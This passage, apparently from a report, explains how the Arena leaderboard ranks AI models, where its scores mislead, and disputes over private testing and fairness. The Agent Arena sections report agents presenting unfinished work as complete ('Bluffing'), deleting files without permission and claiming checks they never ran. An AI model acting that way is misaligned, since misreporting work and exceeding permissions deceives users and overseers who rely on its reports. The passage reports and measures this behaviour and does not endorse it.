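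In the two-model example, giving factuality a weight of 25% means that each percentage point A has above 50% in the votes offsets three points below 50% in factuality. With 60% of the votes, A stays ahead unless its factuality result falls below 20%. With 51%, it loses its lead if that result is below 47%. A model that voters clearly prefer would therefore fall behind its rival only if it were far less accurate, so the weight matters most for models that voters consider almost equal, such as the current leaders.

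A 50% weight would make a point of factuality count as much as a point of votes. No amount of data can show which weight is right, because that depends on how much harm an error would do. Someone writing a party invitation can accept a lower weight on factuality than someone checking the side effects of a medicine. Arena's software could let users choose their own weight, but as of July 2026 they could only switch the 25% version on or off, and it was off by default.

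Factuality's influence also depends on how Arena converts a difference in factuality into a win, a choice that is harder to see than the weight. If the claims in one answer are 95% likely to be true on average and those in the other 85%, Arena has to decide how clear a win that is. It sets the conversion so that factuality results vary as much as human votes do. A steeper conversion would make the same gap a clearer win and give factuality more influence, even with the weight still at 25%.

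Changing the weight would not make serious errors count more than minor ones, because Arena counts every claim in an answer equally. Suppose one answer about a medicine gives nine correct background facts and a dangerously wrong dose. Another gives the right dose and three other correct facts but gets the year of the drug's approval wrong. If the checkers are certain about every claim, the first answer scores 90% and the second 80%, so the first wins the factuality comparison.

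## What an Arena rank says about a particular task

Arena's overall score combines votes on everything its users ask, but most organisations want a model for only a few kinds of work. The best model on average may not be the best one for them. In this invented example, people compare models A and B on everyday questions and on spreadsheets:

| Prompts | A's win rate against B | A's lead in Arena points |
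|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions only | 54% | 28 |
| Spreadsheets only | 35% | −108 |
| Public website: 90% everyday, 10% spreadsheets | 52% | 15 |
| Accounting firm: 30% everyday, 70% spreadsheets | 41% | −65 |

Model B is much better than model A with spreadsheets, but A ranks higher because it is slightly better on everyday questions and few visitors to the public website ask about spreadsheets. If spreadsheets made up more than about 21% of the prompts, B would rank higher without any change to either model.

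The mix of prompts on the real platform changes too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models in March 2026, and it has counted those votes since May. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding, so a model that is good at coding could gain points without improving.

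### How much the order depends on the topic

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rankings differ between topics, using 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt, and software grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters. The researchers then sorted the clusters into 53 broader categories with help from a second language model. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI.

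For each category, they ranked the models by win rate and compared the result with the overall ranking:

| Category | Rank correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front ends | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Very roughly, a correlation of 0.93 means that two rankings put nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order, and 0.60 means seven out of ten. The overall rank is therefore a good guide to how models compare on home repair advice, but a poor guide to how they compare on data analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing, so anyone choosing a model for that work from the top of the main leaderboard would have missed them.

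Some of the difference between categories is noise. A category with few votes produces an unreliable ranking, which lowers its correlation with the overall ranking even if each model is equally good in every category. Users also pick winners when the responses differ little. The data include more than 1,000 prompts that were just a greeting, and users picked a winner in 79% of those battles.

For some questions, the best answer depends on the voter's values. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on these than it did overall, though the sample was small. In 81 battles with a winner, one answer took a side and the other set out several views. Voters chose the answer that took a side 54% of the time, which is consistent with chance. A newspaper and a political campaign might want opposite results here, so an average over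 all voters doesn't help either of them.

The researchers also built a tool that lets people choose their own mixture of prompts. A company that makes tutoring software, for example, can leave out programming, give mathematics and history more weight, and see a new ranking. This corrects for the mismatch between Arena's prompts and the company's work, but the votes still come from Arena's users rather than the pupils who use the software.

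### Categories and the Expert ranking

Arena also publishes rankings for particular kinds of prompt. It tags each message with zero or more categories, such as coding or creative writing. To rank models in a category, it applies the same method as before to only the conversations in that category.

A category ranking is more relevant than the overall one but less precise, because it is based on fewer votes. With a tenth of the votes, the confidence intervals are about three times as wide, so a model whose overall score is known to within 5 points might have a category score known only to within 16.

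Arena offers occupational rankings, which use prompts associated with a particular profession, and, since November 2025, an Expert ranking. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* describes the Expert ranking as containing "only the hardest prompts from expert users", and the company's help page says the prompts are "created by expert contributors". Neither description mentions checking anyone's qualifications. Outsiders can't check them either, because the voting data include the time, language and type of task but not the voter's identity, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes.

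"Expert" is therefore a much weaker label on Arena than in GDPval, where graders had to pass interviews and background checks. It is probably still some evidence of expertise, because Arena voters write their own prompts, and someone who asks a difficult question about drug interactions is more likely than the average visitor to know about medicine. But a student can paste in an exam question without being able to tell which answer is right.

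### Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1

The Expert ranking can give a very different picture of two models that look equal overall. These are Arena's scores for two leading models of December 2025, both now superseded:

| | Overall | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Lead for Claude Opus 4.5 | −5 | 105 |
| Expected win rate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 65% |

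Across all prompts, voters were close to equally likely to prefer either model, but on expert prompts they would have preferred Claude in about two out of three battles. The 110-point change is more than three times the gap between first and fifteenth place on the overall leaderboard of November 2026.

Arena reports the change for each model separately, as an "Expert Advantage" of +85 for Claude and −25 for Grok. Each figure, including its sign, depends on how Arena lines up the scales of the two leaderboards, but the 110-point change in the gap between the models does not.

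Claude went from 5 points behind to far ahead on harder prompts. Harder prompts may widen gaps because weak models can no longer keep up, but that would have left Claude further behind. Either Claude was relatively better at difficult work, or the people who ask difficult questions liked its answers more than other people did. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because the prompts and the voters changed together.

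The same analysis covered 139 models with scores of at least 1300. Models that reason step by step before answering had a median Expert Advantage of +15, and the others had a median of −9. But there are large exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored +85 without extended reasoning and +52 with it. A buyer would do better to look up the particular model than to assume that a reasoning model is best for expert work.

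### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

Categories are broad, so a request to debug one line of code and a request to design a whole program can both be tagged "coding". *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) instead predicts a separate ranking for every prompt.

The method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but makes each model's strength depend on the prompt:

log-odds that A beats B on a prompt = (strength of A on that prompt) − (strength of B on that prompt)

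A language model takes a prompt and estimates the strengths of all the models on it at once. For a request to repair a database query, it might estimate model A's strength at 0.9 and model B's at 0.1. The difference of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of winning the vote. For a request for a love poem, it might estimate A at 0.3 and B at 0.7, which gives A a 40% chance. The ordinary leaderboard gives the single ranking that is best on average across prompts.

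Most prompts on Arena get only one vote, so counting wins can't produce these rankings. The method instead relies on the language model to generalise from similar prompts. If A has won many battles about databases, the language model can learn to rate A highly on a new database question. Its estimates should be most reliable for the kinds of prompt that Arena's users often write, and less reliable for specialised work such as patent law.

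One use of these predictions is routing, in which software sends each request to the model most likely to do well with it. A company could also average the predictions over a few thousand of its own past requests to rank models for its own mix of work. That ranking would still predict which answers Arena's voters prefer, even where those voters are mistaken.

### Do professions prefer different models?

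Arena can't compare professions directly because its voters are anonymous. Scale AI knows something about the voters in its rival ranking, SEAL Showdown, because they already work for the company as contributors. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they get free access to leading models and that voting is voluntary and unpaid.

In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 of Showdown's battles from May 2024 to November 2025. They took each voter's latest job title from their résumé, and a language model sorted the titles into 12 groups. They checked whether letting each model's strength vary by profession fitted the votes better.

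Adding details to a formula always improves its fit to past votes a little, even if the details are irrelevant. The researchers therefore used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the improvement was larger than chance would produce. If profession made no difference, the test statistic would be about 209. It was 393, or 305 after allowing for the prompt's topic. Both results would be very unlikely by chance, so people in different professions prefer different models, even on the same broad topic.

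With so many votes, however, a test can detect very small differences. If the test used all the battles, the improvement beyond chance is about the same as the gain from learning that two models thought to be evenly matched split their votes 52 to 48. This is an average, and the difference may be much larger for some models and tasks. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated all four versions of Claude 4.5 clearly higher than other people did.

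These other people included data and IT specialists, so the comparison isn't really between experts and amateurs. Engineers were also more likely to ask about running and securing large systems, while the others asked more about building AI models. Of the legal questions that lawyers asked, 50.7% counted as highly difficult, as did 61.2% of the medical questions that health professionals asked. Topics like "coding" and "law" are too broad to remove such differences, so the study can't show that a lawyer and a layperson would vote differently on the same two answers.

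This doesn't matter much to a law firm, which wants a model that suits both its lawyers' questions and their judgement. But Scale sells evaluation services and can recruit evaluators from particular professions, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that profession matters. The statistical result is convincing, though its practical importance outside coding is less clear.

### Comparing a new version with an old one

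A company may also want to know whether to replace its current model with the next version. It can convert the gap between the two models' Arena scores into an expected win rate, but this assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every match. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024.

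They expected it to fail for closely related models. Two unrelated models differ in many ways, so one voter may prefer the first for its tone and another may prefer the second for its detail. Two versions of one model share most of these features, so voters can compare only the few things that changed. If the changes are improvements, the new version should win more often than its score suggests.

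The researchers added a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (strength of A − strength of B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. If k is higher for related models, their votes are more decisive than the scores imply. This is what they found, and what it does to two predictions:

| Models compared | k | A predicted 55% becomes | A predicted 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
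| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 57% | 76% |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 56% | 74% |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 | 56% | 72% |

The effect is visible without the formula. Based on the two models' results against the same opponents, the larger version of Llama 3 should have beaten the smaller one in 60.3% of the battles between them that had a winner. It won 64.7% of those 7,797 battles.

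The 1.37 figure leaves out ties, which are more common between related models. Ties made up 44% of votes on two versions of one model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, as Arena does, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.19, and a predicted 70% became only 73%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also suggested a multiplier above 1, but the uncertainty for versions was too wide to rule out no effect.

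The correction barely changes the order of the models. No model in the main data moved more than 8 points or three places, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. People who use Arena to choose between developers can ignore the problem. A developer that wants to know how much better its new version is should ask people to compare it directly with the old one. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, however many there were.

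### Arena votes and correct answers

All these refinements make predictions of votes more precise, but they don't establish whether a higher rank also means better results. Mathematics is one of the few subjects on Arena where researchers can check. Jung and colleagues selected 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer and had two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark the responses. The researchers kept only the 2,143 battles in which the two markers agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest problems.

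Correctness and human preference had a rank correlation of 0.71. Only 23% of battles had one right answer and one wrong one, and users chose the right one in 74% of those. Mistakes were common in problems that needed precise calculation, such as discounts and taxes. Both answers were correct in another 67% of battles, and users still picked a winner in more than half of those, perhaps because they preferred one explanation.

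A weak preference for one model's style can outweigh the other's higher accuracy. Suppose model A solves 80% of problems and model B solves 70%, independently of each other. Only A is right in 24% of battles, and only B is right in 14%. If users choose the right answer in 74% of the battles where only one model is right, and split evenly in the other 62% of battles, A wins 52% overall. If users instead prefer B's style in 55% of those other battles, A wins only 49% overall, and B ranks higher despite being less accurate.

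A category ranking can be much closer to measured accuracy than the overall ranking. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall, first in the votes on mathematical prompts, with 138 wins and 30 losses, and fourth for accuracy. The mathematics ranking didn't put the most accurate model first, but it would have been far more useful than the overall one to a company that needs a model to do algebra.

These results and Arena's factuality ranking, where preference and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, suggest that votes are a reasonable first filter for tasks with a right answer but a poor final test. Mathematics questions are also short, and neither result shows whether Arena's voters would pick the model that does best on a freelance project like those in the Remote Labor Index, which can take a professional days.

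### From votes to work sessions

Long tasks are also hard to judge by vote. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, may work with someone for hours over hundreds of messages. To compare two agents in the usual way, the user would have to supervise the same project twice. So when Arena launched its Agent Arena ranking in June 2026, it gave each user a single agent and scored what happened during the work.

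In one week, people gave these agents 160,480 tasks. The largest groups were writing code (17.5%), research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%). The agents used tools about 16 times per session on average, for example to search the web or run a command.

Arena takes several measurements, which it calls signals, from the record of each session. It started with five and has since changed most of them:

| Signal in June 2026 | What it measured | In the index of November 2026 |
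|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Now called Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint | Same |
| Steerability | Whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user corrects it | Also gives credit for getting things right the first time |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needs to recover from its own error on the command line | Now Bash Reliability, the rate of failed commands |
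| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist | No longer included |

The index gives each of the four remaining signals the same weight, according to the help page that Arena updated on 18 November 2026.

### Random assignment and the treatment effect

Agent Arena chooses the main model at random for each session and doesn't tell the user which one it is. With enough sessions, every model gets about the same mixture of easy and difficult work. If users chose their own agent, the ranking could be badly misleading, because programmers with difficult projects might all pick the strongest model, which would then fail more often than a weak model with easy tasks.

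This makes the comparison a randomised trial, and Arena reports the treatment effect of each model:

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If the first model got half the sessions and the others a quarter each, a simple average over sessions would be 62.5%. Arena corrects for this by giving less weight to sessions with models that it assigns more often, which brings the average back to 60%. It calculates the effects separately for each signal and averages them into a score called "net improvement". Recent sessions count for more than old ones.

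Like HELM's mean win rate, this score depends on which models are in the comparison. Adding a fourth model that completes 80% of its tasks raises the average to 65% and lowers every other model's score by 5 points. Unlike with HELM's measure, the gaps between those models stay the same, so the first model is still 10 points ahead of the second.

A signal that covers only some of the sessions can be misleading even when models are assigned at random. The original steerability score counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Suppose model A makes 10 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 6, while model B makes 40 and fixes 32. A would have scored 60% and B 80%, although B left twice as many mistakes unfixed. On 30 September 2026, Arena therefore changed the score to cover every turn that can be judged. The bash recovery score had the same weakness, because an agent that never caused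 an error got no credit. On 12 October, Arena replaced it with the rate of failures per command, and a language model now decides which commands failed through the agent's own fault.

The company explained both changes openly, and they are clear improvements. But because of them, a score from August 2026 can't be compared with one from November unless Arena has recalculated it.

Task Completion still has a related weakness because it counts only users who click a button. If people who get a bad result from one model complain, while those who get a bad result from another leave, the second model will look better than it is. Arena also sometimes switches models mid-session when a response is likely to fail, which makes it harder to tell which model was responsible for the result.

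### Reading the Agent Arena scores

Agent Arena publishes the cost of a task as well as the score. These are some of the results from late 2026 in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*:

| Model | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | +13.72% | $0.75 |
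| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Max) | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Low) | −4.80% | $0.01 |

Claude Opus 5.5 costs about eight times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scores 6.6 points higher. The score averages completed tasks with praise, corrections and failed commands, so the gap does not mean that Claude completes 6.6% more tasks. Task Completion alone is the better measure for a buyer who cares only about finished work. Cost per task is more useful than the advertised price, because some models take more steps or need more messages from the user to finish the work. In August 2026 Arena also added rankings for particular kinds of agent task, because a single agent ranking mixes different kinds of work, as the text leaderboard does.

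Agent Arena gives better evidence about long tasks than a vote on two short answers does, because people bring their own work and see the results over a whole session. But most of the signals depend on the user's opinion, and someone may approve a financial model without noticing a wrong formula. Arena also found that agents sometimes leave part of a task unfinished and present it as complete, which it calls "Bluffing". If the user believes the agent, they will click "approve" and the task will count as a success.

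Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, looks for such behaviour in the same kind of work session. It counts three types of failure:

- unauthorised action, when an agent does something the user did not ask for or permit;
- false attribution, when it attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts;
- deceptive completion, when it reports a task as complete and it isn't.

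The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and reports that newer generations of models behave better than older ones. But leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that they had not.

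## How stable and how fair the ranking is

A model's rank on Arena can mislead in three ways. The model may have been lucky in its votes, a few unusual votes may decide its place, or Arena may give its developer opportunities that others lack. More votes reduce the effect of luck, which the confidence intervals describe, but don't correct unequal treatment.

Chance alone makes the order of models with similar scores uncertain. Suppose the leader is 2 points ahead and each of the top two scores has a standard error of 3 points (a 95% interval of about ±6). The standard error of the gap is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points. With no other information, the runner-up has roughly a one-in-three chance of being the stronger model.

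### How many votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. They calculated the scores from all the votes.
2. For each vote, they estimated how much the gap between two closely ranked models would change without it.
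3. They removed the votes that did most to keep the higher model ahead.
4. They recalculated the scores and checked whether the order had changed.

Because of the last step, the changes they report are certain, although the shortcut may miss an even smaller set. In May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a similar method and also tested what happens when someone reverses votes instead of removing them. Both teams included basketball results for comparison. The table shows how many changes were enough to put a different model or team first:

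| Data | Votes or games | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, users' votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
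| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these affect a score the most. Removing a loss to an opponent that a model had a 95% chance of beating raises its score almost twice as much as removing a loss to an equal.

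A reversal takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it usually has about the same effect as two removals. The figure of 179 removals for WebDev Arena therefore looks odd, since 12 reversals should correspond to about 24 removals. The 18 removals that Huang and colleagues found is more plausible.

The numbers are so small mainly because the leading models were almost tied. Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times and A wins 501 battles. A leads by 0.7 Arena points, and removing three of its wins puts B ahead. If A wins 550, it leads by 35 points, and putting B ahead requires removing 101 of A's wins.

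Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses experts and carefully written questions. Both may help, but the ranking was also fairly stable when a model judged the answers. Changing the leader then took 40 of 2,400 verdicts. MT-Bench compared only six models of very different abilities, so the wide gaps between them probably explain much of the stability.

Both teams treat a ranking as fragile if changing fewer than 1% of the votes can alter it. This is a strict standard for a large dataset, because even a statistically significant lead can fail it. In 100,000 battles between two models, a lead of 620 wins is just large enough to be significant at the usual 95% level, but removing 621 of the leader's wins, or 0.6% of the votes, would reverse the order.

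Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the model that moved up had to finish with its whole confidence interval above that of the model it overtook. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but in several datasets, changing no more than 5% of the votes was still enough.

Both methods look for the votes whose loss would disrupt the ranking most, but votes are not normally lost that way. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order hardly moved. When Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently in January 2026, it also saw only minimal changes in rank.

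A near-tie is not much of a problem for someone choosing a model. If two votes can swap two models, users like them about equally, and either is a reasonable choice. The exact order matters far more to a developer that wants to announce it has the top model.

### Organised voting

People who want to promote a model can choose how they vote, so random changes to the votes don't reliably show how much they could shift the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite research in which adding a few hundred manipulated votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. Other researchers found that an attacker could accurately identify which model wrote an anonymous answer. Careless voting also distorts the ranking somewhat. In one case study, replacing 10% of the votes with random choices moved two models by up to five places.

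Researchers propose defences such as making voters log in, limiting how fast they can vote and detecting malicious votes. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. A few hundred votes may now change the ranking less than they did in those studies, but Arena doesn't say in its changelog how many manipulated votes the filter catches. Stricter identity checks would make cheating harder but would also put off some of the honest voters the ranking depends on.

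### Llama 4

A developer can also raise its rank without any false votes, by submitting a model made for Arena. In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score that put it in second place. That score came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised for human preference. The downloadable version came 32nd when Arena added it to the leaderboard.

In the statement Willison quotes, Arena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to update its rules. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until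 it can be retested.

The written promise applies to swapping one model for another, but it doesn't prevent a developer from trying many versions on Arena and releasing the one voters like best.

### Private testing

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported how common this was. They combined records of 2 million battles with information on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

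From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main Arena. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. Developers saw the results privately and could choose which model to release. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and they suspect that only some developers knew they could test several models at once.

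LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that big laboratories submit more because they develop more. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

LMArena also rejected the charge that the policy was "unstated", because it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. LMSYS (2024) promised then to make its choice of models public. But LMArena's reply said that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, so the earlier rules evidently had not made this clear.

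### Why the best of several scores is too high

Private testing inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant's score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. With one variant, the average error is zero. With two, the better score is too low only if both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time:

average error of the better score = ¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = +5 points

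With three variants, the average error is +7.5 points. Real errors vary in size and roughly follow a bell curve. The next table assumes a standard error of 10 points, about what 1,000 votes would give:

| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the higher score benefits even if the difference is only noise.

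LMArena's better argument is that the inflation fades as new votes arrive. If the best of 27 variants starts 20 points too high after 1,000 votes and then receives 9,000 more, the error shrinks to about 20 × 1,000/10,000 = 2 points. The company estimates an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is reasonable. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if there are ties.

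Singh and colleagues give much larger figures for the benefit of private testing. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations in which the variants differ in quality, and LMArena points out that the result depends on how large a difference the researchers assumed.

Another experiment in the same paper offers a rough check on these assumptions. Testing 10 variants would yield 100 points only if two variants chosen at random differed by about 73 points on average, and testing 20 would yield 50 points only if they differed by about 30. Two real candidates for Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, a difference of 38 points that includes some noise. One pair is little evidence, but it fits the 50-point figure better than the 100-point one.

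New votes don't remove this larger gain, because voters do prefer the chosen variant. LMArena therefore regards it as an improvement, and says that helping developers find their best models is "a good thing". Users benefit if the variant is better in general. But if it only suits Arena's voters, as the experimental Llama 4 apparently did, a developer that can test 27 variants gains an advantage over one that can test a single model.

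### Unequal numbers of battles

Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the startup Reka.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. It adds in its current policy that it reweights the votes so the sampling doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for unequal sampling, but the scores of rarely shown models stay less certain because they have fewer votes. Developers whose models appear often also see more of what users ask.

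Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Models with public weights but without fully open code and data received 29.7%, and fully open models 8.9%. LMArena objected that the researchers had undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% by its own statistics. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because the researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%.

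### Does the data help?

A developer that connects its model to Arena through its own service can keep every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer could get only the public data or request 20% of the data involving its model. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Past prompts are useful partly because people repeat themselves. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues tested what a developer could gain by training three versions of a small model, which differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena:

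| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled, while the score on general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard results are weak evidence of how people vote on the live site. The objection is partly fair, because the benchmark closely matches the human ranking across ordinary models but may not do so for a model trained on very similar prompts.

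Arena has since published better evidence, which makes it hard to argue that access to its votes gives a developer no advantage on Arena. In October 2026, it reported that it had trained image models on 5 million of its users' votes, combined with rubrics. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The rubrics may account for part of the improvement, and the result may not apply to text models.

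### Removed models

Arena regularly stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired about 88% of models with public weights and 89% of fully open ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is modest and may exist because the open models were weaker or older.

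Removing a model can affect the scores of those that remain. In a simulation with four invented models, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. If the two kinds were equally common, B would win 55% of their battles. If D is removed before the second kind becomes common, B's record includes its easy wins against D but not the harder battles. In the simulation, B and C finished too high and A and D too low. Reweighting can't correct this, because there are no later votes on D to reweight.

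Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that removing an influential model could reorder much of a ranking. Neither team measured how much Arena's actual removals have distorted its leaderboard. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and did not dispute that the records were incomplete.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has followed some of them:

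| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers still receive the results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | The only limit is the capacity of Arena's system |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena can retire a model that is unavailable, outdated, or both worse and more expensive than several others |
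| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all removed models | Arena has kept a public list since June 2025 |

LMArena also introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025. A model that LMArena has tested anonymously carries the label after its release until it has enough new votes. LMArena had first proposed a similar label only for developers that tested more than 10 models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers every anonymously tested model but no longer includes a specific number of votes. The label is a sensible response to scores inflated by luck, but it does nothing about variants tuned to voters' tastes.

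Arena's policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% can still include an unreleased one. Arena now states openly in its *FAQ* that companies "test many variations to find the best one" and presents this as a way for the public to influence which models move forward.

Some later changes have made the ranking fairer. In May 2026, when Arena began counting battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat, it found that a model had an advantage if the earlier answers came from a model made by the same company. Arena now estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores.

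Arena has, however, become less open with its data. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, with the models' identities, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* promised only "a fraction of the data". Outsiders can still inspect the ranking code, but they can't check the full ranking without all the votes.

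### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena's customers include the laboratories on its leaderboard. In September 2025, LMArena introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that tells laboratories and other businesses how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. This figure projects recent sales, about $8.3 million a month, over a full year. Customers pay for what they use, and the income is not guaranteed to recur.

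LMArena raised a $100 million seed round in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, in a round led by Felicis and the University of California's investment office. In October 2026, it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI, both of which Arena ranks.

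These relationships give Arena a reason to keep large laboratories happy. A laboratory that dislikes a rule on private testing could quickly spend less with Arena, whereas a university group with one open model has no such leverage. Paying customers may also learn more about what voters like, which could help them raise their rank even if the scoring is impartial.

Arena now also uses its own benchmark to market its own product, Max, a router that passes work to other companies' models. It advertises Max's "frontier performance in Agent Arena" at a 37% lower cost than the top models.

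Arena responds that it follows published rules. It says any developer may test models before release, its ranking code is public, and developers cannot withdraw a public model once testing has begun. It also argues that private testing and paid evaluation help developers build models that people prefer. Arena has a strong commercial reason to be honest, because a reputation for selling ranks would destroy much of its leaderboard's value.

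There is no public evidence that any customer has bought a higher rank. The more realistic concern is that Arena's many smaller decisions, such as how often to show a model, when to retire it and how many variants to test, affect customers and non-customers differently. An independent auditor could check for this by comparing Arena's customer list with its complete records of votes, private tests and removals. The published data are not enough for this check.

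## What expert comparison costs

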